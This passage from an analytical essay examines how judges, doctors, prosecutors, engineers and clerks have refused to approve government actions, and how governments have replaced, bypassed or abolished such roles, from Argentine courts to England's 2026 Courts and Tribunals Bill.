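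Two of the 16 subpoenas went to the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whose chair, Jerome Powell, had resisted Trump's demands for lower interest rates. Both were for records about the renovation of the bank's buildings and Powell's testimony to Congress about it. On 11 March 2026 Chief Judge James Boasberg quashed (cancelled) both. He found that their main purpose was to pressure Powell to give in or resign, and that the government had "essentially zero evidence" of a crime.

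On 17 June Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz, a George W. Bush appointee, quashed six subpoenas to Minnesota officials, including Governor Tim Walz. Prosecutors had demanded records about the state's cooperation with immigration enforcement. Schiltz called the prosecutors' stated purpose "risible" and had no doubt that they were trying to harass or coerce opponents. In July a Trump-appointed judge blocked a demand for the names and home addresses of thousands of people who had worked on the 2020 election in Fulton County, Georgia. The deadline for prosecuting any crime in that election had already passed.

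A decision to quash a subpoena needs little enforcement, because the recipient keeps the documents and prosecutors have to go back to court if they want to punish the recipient for that. The count of 16 is weak evidence of how often judges refuse, because nobody outside the government knows how many subpoenas it issued or how many recipients quietly complied.

Orders that require the government to act have fared worse. In March 2025 Boasberg ordered officials to turn back planes carrying Venezuelan detainees out of the country, but the detainees ended up in a prison in El Salvador. He found probable cause for criminal contempt in April, and an appeals panel threw out that finding in August. By July 2025, according to a Washington Post analysis, plaintiffs or judges had accused the administration of defying or evading rulings in about a third of some 165 lawsuits in which courts had ruled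 against it.

In January 2026 Schiltz listed 96 court orders that he said the immigration agency ICE had violated in 74 cases since the start of the month. He had summoned the agency's acting director to explain why it was still holding one man despite an order. After ICE released the man, Schiltz cancelled the hearing. The threat of contempt got him released, but a judge cannot summon an agency head over every late release.

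### When judges rule against governments

Judges who resist the executive may act out of self-interest as well as courage. Gretchen Helmke's *The Logic of Strategic Defection* (2002) examines more than 7,500 individual decisions by Argentine Supreme Court justices between 1976 and 1995. Argentina's new rulers had often replaced the court, so justices had reason to fear the next government as well as the current one. Decisions against the government clustered at the end of weak governments, under both military rule and democracy. Helmke calls this strategic defection, meaning that judges turn against a government that is losing power to improve their standing with its successor. Graver suspects a similar motive in some German judges who grew more lenient late in the war.

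If that pattern is common, insecure judges are least likely to refuse when a ruler is strongest, which is when a refusal would be most valuable. Their rulings may still speed up the fall of a government already in trouble.

Judges also consider whether anyone will obey them. In *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2005), Georg Vanberg models a parliamentary majority that can evade a ruling if voters don't notice or don't mind. In his model, a court that expects evasion is cautious, and it rules more boldly when the public supports it and can easily see whether politicians comply. Vanberg tested this on decisions of Germany's constitutional court from the 1980s and 1990s, assuming that voters would struggle to spot evasion in complicated policy areas. The court was more likely to strike down laws in simpler areas. This fits the idea that clear rules are easier for the public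 to defend, although judges may also defer on complicated subjects because they are less sure of the answer.

Courts can themselves try to make evasion more visible by publicising their rulings. Jeffrey Staton found in *Judicial Power and Strategic Communication in Mexico* (2010) that Mexico's Supreme Court was more likely to issue press releases about rulings against the government.

### Do strong courts protect democracy?

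Cross-national studies compare countries by whether their courts constrain the executive. Douglas Gibler and Kirk Randazzo's *Testing the Effects of Independent Judiciaries on the Likelihood of Democratic Backsliding* (2011) covers 163 countries from 1960 to 2000. Countries with established independent courts were less likely to move towards authoritarianism, but countries with newly independent courts were not.

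*How Democracies Prevail* (2021), by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, separates a democracy's chance of avoiding decline from its chance of surviving once decline has begun. They counted 59 episodes of substantial decline since 1993, which ended 36 democracies, and estimated that only about one in five democracies survives once decline begins. Democracies with strong judicial constraints on the executive were more resilient. Wealthier countries were more likely to avoid decline, but no more likely to stop it once it had started.

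Both results could arise even if courts did nothing, because strong democracies also produce strong courts. In a hypothetical set of 100 countries, 50 have deep democratic habits, and 40 of those have strong courts. Only 10 of the other 50 do. If 5% of the first group and 40% of the second backslide, regardless of their courts, then 12% of the countries with strong courts would backslide, compared with 33% of those with weak ones, and courts would seem to cut the risk by almost two-thirds.

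Researchers try to remove this effect by comparing countries with similar incomes and democratic histories, or by measuring the courts some years before the decline. These methods help, but habits of obeying the law are hard to measure. A leader who plans to seize power may also weaken the courts first, which would make the weak courts an early part of the decline rather than a separate cause. Gibler and Randazzo's finding about established courts has a similar problem, since a court can only become established in a country that has left it alone for some time.

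The measures can also overlap. Many recent studies measure judicial constraints with an index from V-Dem, a research project that surveys experts on each country's politics. The index is based partly on whether the executive respects the constitution and complies with court rulings, so a president who ignores judges lowers the country's score even if the judges resisted as firmly as they could.

Better evidence comes from changes whose timing had nothing to do with politics. In 2010 Pakistan took the choice of senior judges away from the president and gave it to a commission dominated by judges. Existing judges left at a fixed retirement age, so some courts received new judges sooner than others, regardless of how the government was behaving. Sultan Mehmood used these differences in *The Impact of Presidential Appointment of Judges* (2022) to estimate that presidential appointment led the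 government to seize additional land worth 0.14% of GDP every year. This is unusually direct evidence that who the judges are affects what a government can take, although land disputes differ greatly from a coup. The 26th Amendment ended the judges' majority on the commission in 2024.

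## Case reports of doctors, prosecutors and engineers who refuse to sign

General Musharraf lost about 60 judges in a day and still found enough to fill a court. Replacements are harder to find where the law restricts who may do the work. Only licensed doctors may practise medicine, which limits how many people a government can ask. Doctors also share an ethics code, which makes them more likely to refuse the same things. A licensing board can end the career of a doctor who breaks that code. In the formula for the chance that at least one of n people approves, the licensing requirement lowers n, while the code and the board lower each person's chance of agreeing.

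But governments grant these monopolies and can make exceptions to them. Many of the best-known ethics codes also come from private associations, which can expel a member but cannot take away a licence.

### Doctors and executions

In February 2006 California was preparing to execute Michael Morales, who had murdered 17-year-old Terri Winchell in 1981. The state used one drug to make the prisoner unconscious, a second to paralyse him and a third to stop his heart. If the first drug failed, the second would hide his agony. A federal judge, Jeremy Fogel, saw signs that some prisoners might have been awake during earlier executions. He let the state choose between using only an anaesthetic and having an expert confirm that Morales was unconscious.

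The state chose the expert and recruited two anaesthesiologists. An appeals court then made clear that they would have to step in if Morales woke or seemed to be in pain. They thought it unethical to help kill him and withdrew shortly before the execution was due. Officials turned to the other option, but Fogel required someone licensed to inject drugs to give the anaesthetic, and they found nobody before the death warrant expired at midnight.

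California has not executed anyone since. The two doctors' withdrawal stopped one execution and led to hearings in which Fogel found serious faults in the state's procedures. Later lawsuits and the governor's 2019 moratorium did more to prevent further executions.

Missouri had the same problem that summer. After the surgeon who ran its executions testified that he was dyslexic and sometimes changed the doses, a federal judge ordered the state to use an anaesthesiologist. The state wrote to 298 anaesthesiologists living near the prison, and none would help. If each had a 1% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance of all 298 refusing would be only about 5%.

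The ethics code may explain less of the 298 doctors' refusal than it seems to. In a survey of American doctors published in 2001, Neil Farber and colleagues found that 41% would carry out at least one task in an execution that the American Medical Association forbids, and only 3% knew of any guidelines on the subject. But saying yes on a questionnaire doesn't commit a doctor to anything, and some of the 298 may have ignored the letter rather than refused. Later, in 2010, the American Board of Anesthesiology warned that it could withdraw certification from members who took part in lethal injections, and many hospitals will not employ an anaesthesiologist without it.

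States then found several ways around the doctors, the simplest of which was to stop relying on them. An appeals court ruled in 2007 that Missouri did not have to use an anaesthesiologist, and in 2008 the Supreme Court upheld Kentucky's execution method, in which a phlebotomist (someone trained to draw blood) and an emergency medical technician inserted the needles. Kentucky forbids doctors to do more than certify the death.

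Other states protected doctors who were willing to take part. When North Carolina's medical board threatened in 2007 to discipline doctors who did more than attend an execution, the prison department sued. The state's supreme court ruled two years later that the board could not punish doctors for a task that state law gave them. Several states have passed laws to hide who takes part. Georgia made the identities of its execution staff and drug suppliers a state secret in 2013. This secrecy makes it hard for medical boards to punish doctors who participate and prevents outsiders from knowing how many refuse.

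The newest execution methods need less medical skill. In 2022 Alabama called off the execution of Kenneth Smith because staff could not get a needle into a vein. In January 2024 it killed him with nitrogen gas delivered through a mask. American states executed more than 40 people in 2025, the most in over a decade, so the medical profession's opposition has not given it a veto over the death penalty.

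Some doctors take part in executions for humane reasons. Atul Gawande, a surgeon and writer, interviewed four doctors and a nurse who had helped with executions, and some of them felt they should not abandon a dying person to untrained guards. That is a fair argument about any single execution, but a doctor's presence also helps a state persuade a court that its method is humane.

### Psychologists at Guantánamo

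Psychologists advised interrogators at the American prison at Guantánamo Bay, and two psychologists designed the CIA's harshest methods. Justice Department lawyers relied partly on the presence of medical and psychological staff when they advised that those methods were not torture. That made the staff's role close to a sign-off, although the psychologists were there to make the interrogations possible.

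In 2006, the American Medical Association and the American Psychiatric Association told their members not to take part in interrogations. The Pentagon responded that it would prefer psychologists to psychiatrists as advisers. The American Psychological Association had a looser policy, and in July 2015 an investigation it had commissioned found that some of its officials had worked with the Defense Department to keep the policy loose. The next month, its governing council voted 157 to 1 to ban members from national security interrogations. The ban also covered most other work with detainees at Guantánamo, unless the psychologist worked for the detainees or an independent body.

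By December the general responsible for the prison had ordered psychologists to withdraw from a wide range of work with detainees. An association with no authority over the armed forces had changed military practice within four months. But the ban came more than a decade after the worst abuses, when only about 100 men remained in the camp and interrogation was no longer its main activity. It also stopped psychologists from treating detainees. Some military psychologists asked for an exception, which the council rejected in 2018 after opponents argued that prisoners could not trust a therapist who answered to their jailers.

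Punishment afterwards was weak. The Texas licensing board dismissed a complaint against James Mitchell, one of the two designers of the CIA's interrogation programme. If a profession wants its members to believe they will lose their licences for taking part, a board eventually has to revoke someone's licence.

### The case against Eric Adams

Prosecutors have professional duties too, but they work in a hierarchy whose leaders can usually sign for them. In September 2024 a grand jury indicted Eric Adams, then the mayor of New York, on charges that included bribery and soliciting illegal foreign donations. On 10 February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, told Manhattan's federal prosecutors to ask the court to drop the case. He said he had not assessed the evidence, and argued mainly that the case interfered with Adams's re-election campaign and limited how much Adams could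 help with immigration enforcement. The Justice Department would keep the right to charge Adams again.

Danielle Sassoon, whom the administration had put in charge of the Manhattan office weeks earlier, refused and resigned. In a letter to the attorney general, she described a meeting at which the mayor's lawyers had, in her view, offered his help on immigration in exchange for a dismissal, which the lawyers denied. Bove moved the case to the department's public corruption unit in Washington, where more prosecutors resigned. At least seven prosecutors had resigned by 14 February.

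That day Bove held a video call with the lawyers left in the unit and told them to find someone to sign. Edward Sullivan, a veteran prosecutor, agreed, reportedly to protect his colleagues. Bove and another senior official also put their names on the motion. The refusals delayed the government by four days, but Bove could probably have filed the motion without those who resigned.

He also had a serious argument. Voters elect a president partly to set priorities for prosecution, and he told Sassoon that her oath did not entitle her to substitute her own policy for the administration's. Few people would want prosecutors to be able to continue a case when everyone above them wants it dropped. Sassoon answered that the law gives no one discretion to dismiss a case in exchange for political help.

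The motion still needed a judge's permission. The government and Adams now both wanted the case dismissed, so nobody in court opposed the motion, and Judge Dale Ho appointed an outside lawyer, Paul Clement, to advise him. On 2 April Ho dismissed the case "with prejudice", so prosecutors could never bring those charges again. He wrote that "everything here smacks of a bargain". If the department could revive the charges at will, the mayor's freedom would seem to depend on how well he carried out its immigration policy.

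Ho could not have made the government prosecute a case it had abandoned, but he could stop it from using the charges as leverage over the mayor. The resignation letters helped by putting on record what an unopposed motion would have left out, although Bove had already written much of this in his memo.

### The indictments of Comey and James

An indictment needs a government lawyer's signature as well as a grand jury's vote. In September 2025 Trump publicly demanded action against James Comey, the former FBI director, and Letitia James, New York's attorney general. Erik Siebert, then the chief federal prosecutor in eastern Virginia, had declined to charge either of them because of a lack of evidence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bondi Seeks to Revive Criminal Indictments of Comey, James*. He resigned under pressure on 19 September. Attorney General Pam Bondi replaced him with Lindsey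 Halligan, an insurance lawyer who had worked for Trump and had never prosecuted a case. On 25 September, five days before the time limit on the main charge ran out, a grand jury indicted Comey for lying to Congress. Another grand jury indicted James for bank fraud two weeks later. Both defendants denied the charges.

Halligan replaced Siebert in less than a week. The Senate normally has to confirm a US attorney, the chief federal prosecutor of a district, but the attorney general may fill a vacancy for 120 days. After that, the choice passes to the district's judges, according to JURIST's *Criminal cases against Comey, James dismissed* (2025). Siebert had already used up the 120 days, so on 24 November Judge Cameron McGowan Currie ruled that Halligan's appointment was unlawful and threw out both indictments.

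The court dismissed the indictments because Halligan had obtained them alone (Goudsward, 2026, *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases*). Courts usually let an indictment stand if a prosecutor with valid authority also took part. In Nevada, for instance, a judge disqualified the acting US attorney, Sigal Chattah, from several cases but left the indictments in place. Prosecutors in Halligan's office had reportedly advised against charging Comey, and none joined her before the grand jury. Each of them could be replaced, but because they all stayed out, the government had only Halligan's invalid signature.

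Currie's dismissals allowed the government to bring the charges again, but two more grand juries refused to indict James, and Currie had suggested that the time limit on the Comey charges had already passed. Halligan stayed in the job for another two months, which frustrated judges in the district, according to Axios' *Prosecutors defiant as they appeal Comey, James dismissals* (2025).

The government's appeal reached a three-judge panel on 15 September 2026. *Appeals court mentions Judge Cannon as Trump DOJ tries to revive Comey* (Naham, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer called the problem a mere "error in the title" and asked the court to respect the grand juries' decisions. The argument has some merit, because the grand jurors did vote for both indictments. But they heard only from Halligan, and if her lack of authority made no difference, the rules on appointment would have little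 force. Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments* reports that two of the three judges seemed to agree that the faulty appointment doomed the cases. The panel had not ruled by early December.

### Who may appoint the prosecutor

Halligan's was one of several such appointments. Chattah became Nevada's interim US attorney in April 2025. Both of the state's senators opposed her, so she was unlikely to be confirmed. *Supreme Court to Weigh Chattah's Fight to Lead Nevada Prosecutors* (Sheehan, 2026) reports that just before her 120-day interim term ran out, Chattah resigned and Bondi named her "first assistant", the second-in-command. A 1998 law lets a first assistant fill in when the top job is vacant, so Chattah kept running the office.

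Three federal appeals courts have rejected manoeuvres of this kind. The first ruled against Alina Habba in New Jersey in December 2025, and she resigned but said she would return if the government won, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Asks Full Third Circuit to Allow Habba Appointment* (2026). A second court ruled against Chattah in August 2026. Days later, a third found that John Sarcone was serving unlawfully in northern New York when he demanded documents from Letitia James, according to CBS News' *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed*.

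In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Sauer, Duva and colleagues ask the Supreme Court, on the government's behalf, whether someone who becomes first assistant after the vacancy arises can be the acting officer. They also ask whether the department may delegate most of a US attorney's duties to someone who is not the acting officer. The second question matters more for substitutability, because a yes would let the attorney general give nearly all of the job's powers to anyone. The government says that administrations of both parties have used first assistants in this way for 25 years, and that the Nevada ruling affects offices handling over 8,000 cases a year. The justices were due to consider the petitions on 4 December 2026. Chattah remains in office because the ruling against her is on hold.

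Even when judges choose a US attorney themselves, the appointment may not last. The Washington Examiner's *Tensions and deadlocks over Trump’s US attorney picks hit fever pitch* reports that Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, dismissed several judge-appointed US attorneys by social media post. In October 2026 a judge on the West Coast ruled that a president acting alone cannot fire such a prosecutor. Seidel's *Federal appeals panel considers who can fire top federal prosecutors* covers the appeal, in which the government's lawyer argued that prosecutors have so much power that voters must be able to blame the president for how it is used. Donald Verrilli, arguing against the government, replied that Congress wanted the Senate to confirm these prosecutors and that the administration was evading that rule.

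Junior prosecutors have some protection, but it works slowly. A judge ruled that the Justice Department broke the law when it fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*. The ruling came more than a year after she lost her job in July 2025. Losing a lawsuit that late does little to deter a government that only needs a signature this week.

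### Engineers and the seal

In most of the United States, a builder cannot get a permit for a large structure unless a licensed professional engineer has put a personal seal on the drawings. The seal means the engineer prepared or supervised the design and takes responsibility for it. The National Society of Professional Engineers tells its members to put public safety first and not to approve designs that fall short of accepted standards.

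Engineers can lose their licences for sealing drawings carelessly. In 1981, two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. Missouri later revoked the licences of two engineers, including the one whose seal was on the drawings. He argued that he had relied on others to check the connection that failed, but the state held him responsible. Few other sign-off roles carry such a strong penalty for approving work without checking it.

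Many engineers never need a seal, however, because most states exempt those who work for manufacturers. The engineers who built the space shuttle's booster rockets at Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, worked without the protection of a seal. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast in Florida, they warned NASA that the cold could stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. They advised against launching the shuttle Challenger the next morning. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk in private. After one senior manager told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, Lund changed his mind.

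NASA wanted the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, who directed the booster project and was Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, would normally have signed it, but he refused. His superior in Utah, Joe Kilminster, signed instead and faxed the page to Florida. The next morning, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

McDonald's refusal barely delayed the company, because the form needed Thiokol's signature, not his in particular. It also failed as a warning, because the NASA officials who made the final decision to launch had never heard about the engineers' objections, according to the presidential commission that investigated the accident. If the rules had required someone to report a refusal up the chain of command, McDonald's refusal might have had more influence than the signature did.

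McDonald gained more leverage by testifying than he had ever had as a signatory. Thiokol moved him to a lesser job after he told the commission what had happened. When members of Congress then threatened the company's contracts, it assigned him to redesign the joint.

Challenger was a safety dispute between a company and its customer. There is very little evidence about engineers who refuse to authorise coercion, for instance by declining to seal the plans of a detention camp. Their codes deal much more with whether a structure is safe than with what it is used for. Architects have gone a little further. Since 2020 the American Institute of Architects has forbidden its members to design execution chambers or cells for prolonged solitary confinement, but governments can hire architects who don't belong to it. At Google in 2018, thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to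 analyse drone footage, and the company let it lapse. No law required those engineers' approval, but they had leverage because Google needed their work.

### The Kentucky clerk

Kim Davis was the elected clerk of Rowan County, Kentucky, where marriage licences carried her name. After the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015, she stopped issuing licences to anyone, saying that her name on the form would mean approving a marriage her faith rejected. She had no professional licence or professional body to support her refusal.

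Davis's duty was ministerial, and a federal judge ordered her to perform it. When she still refused, he jailed her for contempt on 3 September. Five of her six deputies, all except her son, told the judge they would issue marriage licences, and couples received them the next morning. Davis left jail after five nights and agreed not to interfere, though she had the forms altered to remove her name.

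That December a new governor ordered clerks' names removed from the marriage license form, and in 2016 the legislature made the change permanent. This was what Davis had asked for, and it meant that couples in Kentucky no longer needed a clerk's personal endorsement to marry. She lost her bid for re-election in 2018. A jury later awarded $50,000 each to two men she had turned away, and in November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal.

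To her supporters, Davis was doing what the anaesthesiologists had done, refusing to put her name to or take part in something she thought gravely wrong. A test of sincerity would not distinguish the two refusals. The main difference is who the refusals burdened. The doctors kept the state from killing a man, while Davis kept couples from exercising a right that a court had just recognised.

### How hard each person was to replace

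| Decision | Who else could approve it | How long the refusal held |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger launch, 1986 | The manager's superior | Less than an evening |
| Dropping the Adams case, 2025 | Other department lawyers, including Bove | Four days |
| Charging Comey, 2025 | Anyone the attorney general could validly appoint | Six days, but a court undid the result |
| Rowan County licences, 2015 | Any deputy clerk | About ten weeks |
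| Missouri executions, 2006 | Any willing anaesthesiologist | About a year, until a court dropped the requirement |
| Morales execution, 2006 | Anyone willing who was licensed to inject drugs | Past the warrant's deadline; no execution since |

The number of people who resigned is a poor guide to how long a refusal held. At least seven prosecutors left over the Adams case and delayed the motion to dismiss by four days, while two anaesthesiologists stopped an execution. Sassoon and McDonald each had a superior who could approve the same act, but no prison warden could stand in for an anaesthesiologist, and other anaesthesiologists were unwilling to.

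Davis held out longer than the prosecutors, even though her deputies could have acted in her place, because they worked for her and did not act until a judge intervened. The prosecutors answered to superiors, who overcame their refusals.

A deadline also helps anyone trying to stop an act that must happen before it. California had until midnight to find someone, and prosecutors in eastern Virginia had only days left to charge Comey. Halligan's flawed appointment was so damaging partly because there was no time to redo the work properly.

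## The historical record of governments removing or bypassing these roles

Getting around refusals one case at a time is slow, because the next official may refuse too. A government that expects many refusals may prefer to change the role itself. It can abolish, bypass or capture the role, or keep the role and its holders but require fewer of them to agree.

### Abolishing the role

Under India's criminal procedure code of 1898, provincial governments could introduce or withdraw jury trials by order for particular districts and offences outside the largest cities. A judge who disagreed with a verdict could refer the case to the High Court, which could convict someone the jury had acquitted.

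The best-known referral came after Kawas Nanavati, a naval officer, shot his wife's lover dead in 1959. A Bombay jury acquitted him by eight votes to one, and the High Court then convicted him of murder. India's Law Commission had recommended abolishing juries the year before the shooting, and some states had already withdrawn them, though people often blame this case for the end of Indian juries. Parliament left juries out of a new code in 1973. Abolition was easy partly because the constitution didn't protect juries and judges could already overturn an acquittal.

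South Africa abolished juries in 1969, when hardly anyone still used them. The law had long let defendants choose a judge instead, and because jurors were white, Black defendants had little reason to regret the change.

### Sending cases to a different court

In December 1933 Germany's highest criminal court sentenced Marinus van der Lubbe to death for setting fire to the Reichstag, the parliament building. It acquitted his four Communist co-defendants for lack of evidence. The judges did not oppose the regime, and their judgment still blamed Communists for the fire, but the acquittals angered Hitler. In April 1934 a new law moved treason cases to a People's Court. Each panel had two professional judges and three lay members, drawn mostly from the Nazi party's organisations, the armed forces and the police. Defendants could not appeal.

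The old court went on hearing other cases. The new one, which the government had set up to avoid one kind of acquittal, imposed a few dozen death sentences in 1939 and about 2,000 in 1944. By then its president was Roland Freisler, who had met Kreyssig at the justice ministry.

Britain had a better reason for bypassing juries in Northern Ireland. In 1972, the deadliest year of the conflict, a commission under Lord Diplock, a senior judge, reported that paramilitaries were intimidating witnesses and jurors. It also feared that mainly Protestant juries would acquit loyalists against the evidence. From 1973, judges sitting alone tried murder, explosives charges and other offences linked to the conflict, in what people called Diplock courts. They had to give written reasons for a conviction, which juries do not give, and the defendant had an automatic right of appeal.

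Critics said the Diplock commission had little evidence that anyone was threatening jurors. In 1983 a judge sitting without a jury jailed 22 people on the word of one IRA informer, Christopher Black, and the appeal court later quashed 18 of the convictions. Parliament ended the Diplock system in 2007 but let the chief prosecutor order judge-alone trials case by case. That power was meant to lapse after two years, but Parliament has kept renewing it, long after the 1998 peace agreement.

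### Requiring fewer votes

Louisiana's constitutional convention of 1898 let nine of twelve jurors convict in many serious cases. Its leaders said openly that they had met to establish white supremacy. Federal law no longer let states bar Black citizens from juries outright, but under the new rule a jury's white majority could ignore two or three Black jurors. The state raised the threshold to ten jurors in the 1970s.

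If each of twelve jurors independently has a 95% chance of voting to convict, requiring ten votes instead of twelve raises the chance of a conviction from 54% to 98%, and requiring nine raises it to 99.8%. Real jurors influence one another, but holdouts were common. In 2018 The Advocate, a Louisiana newspaper, examined nearly 1,000 convictions for which it could find the jury's vote and found that about 40% had at least one dissenter.

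In 2018, Louisiana's voters restored the requirement of unanimous jury verdicts for new crimes. In Ramos v. Louisiana (2020), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires unanimity in every state, which also ended Oregon's rule allowing non-unanimous verdicts. A year later the Court refused to extend the ruling to prisoners whose appeals were already over, and many people therefore stayed in prison on verdicts that would now be invalid.

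England has allowed ten of twelve jurors to convict since 1967 because criminals were bribing and threatening jurors, and under unanimity they needed only one to prevent a conviction. During the Second World War, Britain cut most juries from twelve to seven, as an MP recalled in a debate reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18*. If each juror independently had a 95% chance of voting to convict, all seven would do so about 70% of the time. The twelve-person jury returned after the war.

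### Replacing the people who approve

In 2010 the Hungarian party Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to write a new constitution alone. From January 2012 it cut judges' retirement age from 70 to 62. This removed more than 200 judges, around a tenth of the total, including many court presidents. The government said it was bringing judges into line with other workers. In November 2012 the European Union's top court held that such an abrupt change was unlawful age discrimination. Hungary raised the age to 65 in stages and offered the judges their jobs back or compensation. By then other people had filled the senior posts, and many judges chose compensation.

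Poland tried something similar in 2018, lowering the retirement age for its Supreme Court from 70 to 65. The change required about a third of the judges to retire, including the court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf. The constitution protected her six-year term, and she kept coming to work. In October the EU court ordered Poland to suspend the change while it considered the case, and parliament reversed it within weeks. This time the EU court acted within months, before the government could fill most of the vacancies.

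Poland's ruling party had more lasting success with the council that nominates judges. It gave parliament the power to choose the council's judicial members. The party lost power in 2023, but its ally, President Andrzej Duda, would not sign the new government's law to undo the change, so the requirement for his sign-off protected an institution the party had captured.

A government can also leave every judge in place and outvote them by adding seats, which Americans call court-packing. Franklin Roosevelt proposed this in 1937, after the US Supreme Court had struck down several of his economic laws. He asked for up to six extra justices, one for each sitting justice over 70. At first he said that elderly judges were falling behind with their work. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes replied that the Court was up to date, which exposed Roosevelt's real motive. Democrats held about three-quarters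 of the Senate, yet it voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee. By then the Court had begun to uphold his laws, though historians disagree about whether the threat influenced it.

### Removing job protection

Officials can keep their legal power to refuse but lose the job security that lets them use it. In the United States, the government must give a reason for dismissing most career civil servants, and they can appeal. In January 2025 Donald Trump revived a plan from his first term to remove these protections from staff who influence policy. The federal personnel office issued the final rule in February 2026 and expected it to cover about 50,000 jobs. There is a fair argument for the rule, since managers find it slow to dismiss poor performers and voters expect officials to carry out an elected president's programme. But it also makes it riskier for officials to refuse and lets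 the government replace them faster.

Immigration judges have never had much protection from dismissal. They work for the Justice Department, and in many cases the government needs an order from one of them to deport someone. During 2025 the department dismissed about 100 of its roughly 700 immigration judges and brought in military lawyers as temporary judges.

### England's Courts and Tribunals Bill

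In England and Wales, magistrates, mostly unpaid volunteers, try minor crimes without a jury, and the Crown Court tries the most serious crimes with one. Either court can hear "either-way" offences, such as theft and many assaults, but the defendant can insist on a jury.

At the end of June 2026, nearly 81,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court, almost double the number in 2020, according to Reuters' *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026). Almost a third had waited a year or longer. Anderson (2026) notes in *Court reform and the future of jury trials* that courts were listing some trials for as late as 2030. Witnesses forget things during such long waits, and some victims give up.

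The government asked a retired judge, Brian Leveson, to review the system, and on 25 February 2026 it introduced a bill that went further than he advised. The Ministry of Justice's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026) sets out the original plan, including a new "Bench Division" of the Crown Court where judges would sit alone.

| | Leveson's advice | Bill in February 2026 | After the October changes |
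|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant's right to choose a jury | End it for some offences with a maximum of two years or less | End it for all either-way offences | As in February |
| Either-way cases in the Crown Court likely to bring three years or less | A judge and two magistrates | A judge alone | A jury |
| Longest sentence magistrates can give | 12 months | Up to 18 or 24 months | As in February |
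| Long, technical fraud cases | A judge alone | A judge alone | As in February |

David Lammy, the justice minister who proposed reducing jury trials, said in 2025 that doing so would speed up justice, Reuters reports. Opponents mostly accepted that the court delays were intolerable but blamed them on years of underinvestment. Siân Berry, a Green MP, said the government's impact assessment showed that the bill would halve the number of jury trials, according to Parallel Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026).

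On 10 March the House of Commons approved the bill in principle by 304 votes to 203. Ten Labour MPs voted against their government and 90 did not vote, according to New Law Journal's *MPs dissent but deliver on jury trials* (2026). Some of the 90 may have been absent for ordinary reasons. If all of them had voted no, the bill would still have passed by 11 votes, but six more Labour MPs switching from yes to no would then have defeated it.

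Lawyers campaigned hard against the jury plans. A letter opposing them had 3,236 signatories, including a former chief prosecutor, 22 retired judges and more than 300 senior barristers. RollOnFriday reports that the barrister Flora Page resigned from the board that oversees legal regulators so that she could speak freely. Riel Karmy-Jones, who chaired the Criminal Bar Association, criticised the government's arithmetic, saying ministers expected magistrates to do in 8,500 days work that took the Crown Court 24,000. Barristers had an interest in the outcome because they earn their living from jury trials, but that does not make the criticism wrong.

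In committee, members voted nine to six to keep the government's clauses ending the right to choose a jury, according to Law Gazette. In June the Commons justice committee, which includes government MPs, concluded that ministers should have produced firmer evidence of how much time judge-alone trials would save. The hurry was also harder to defend because the reforms would not start before March 2028.

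The committee also worried about race. In 2022, 26% of Black defendants chose a Crown Court trial, compared with 15% of white defendants, according to Morning Star's *Cuts to jury trials could have ‘far-reaching’ effect on race relations* (2026). Lammy himself found in 2017 that juries were one of the few parts of the system where ethnic minority defendants did not fare worse.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July. On 4 October his justice secretary, Alex Norris, dropped the Bench Division, saying he had "heard the strength of feeling". The Ministry of Justice's announcement, *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026), called juries the cornerstone of British justice. No one can know whether Starmer would have backed down too, but a new leader can abandon a predecessor's policy with much less damage to his own reputation.

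Much of the bill survived. Courts, rather than defendants, will decide where to try either-way cases, which the ministry says will stop people accused of minor crimes from gaming the system. Magistrates will be able to keep more serious cases because they can pass longer sentences. The law reform charity JUSTICE points out that people convicted by magistrates would also lose their automatic right to a full rehearing in the Crown Court. Andrew Thomas, the Criminal Bar Association's new chair, thanked the government for listening but said that "a severe threat to our trial by jury remains".

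Under the English bill, ministers could raise the limit on magistrates' sentences by regulation, without a new act of Parliament, though to no more than 24 months. Indian provinces could similarly withdraw juries by order.

The change matters for political cases as well as shoplifting. In 2022 a jury in Bristol acquitted four people of criminal damage, which is often an either-way offence, over the toppling of a statue of the slave trader Edward Colston. In Parallel Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Fifth sitting) Debate* (2026), Berry argued that ending the right to choose a jury in effect abolishes "jury equity", a British term for nullification. That overstates the effect, because courts would still send many either-way cases to a jury, though protesters could no longer insist on one.

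Magistrates may not cope with the extra work. An MP said that magistrates' courts had a backlog of 379,000 cases and that the number of magistrates had fallen from 28,300 to 14,600 in 20 years. The government wants 21,000 by 2028–29. Scottish Legal News' *Westminster’s Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials* reports that the justice committee called that target unrealistic, while ministers say they are on track, with 655 appointments between April and June 2026, up from 384 a year earlier.

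The Courts and Tribunals Bill is not yet law. It finished its Commons stages on 13 October and on 1 December reached report stage in the House of Lords, where members debate detailed amendments (UK Parliament, 2026). It still needs a third reading there, and the Commons must agree to any changes the Lords make.

### What made removal cheap or costly

A large majority helps a government only if its own members support what it is trying to do. Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to rewrite the constitution. Democratic senators blocked Roosevelt's bill to add Supreme Court justices, even though he led their party. Labour won 411 of the 650 Commons seats in 2024 and still gave up its plan for judge-alone trials.

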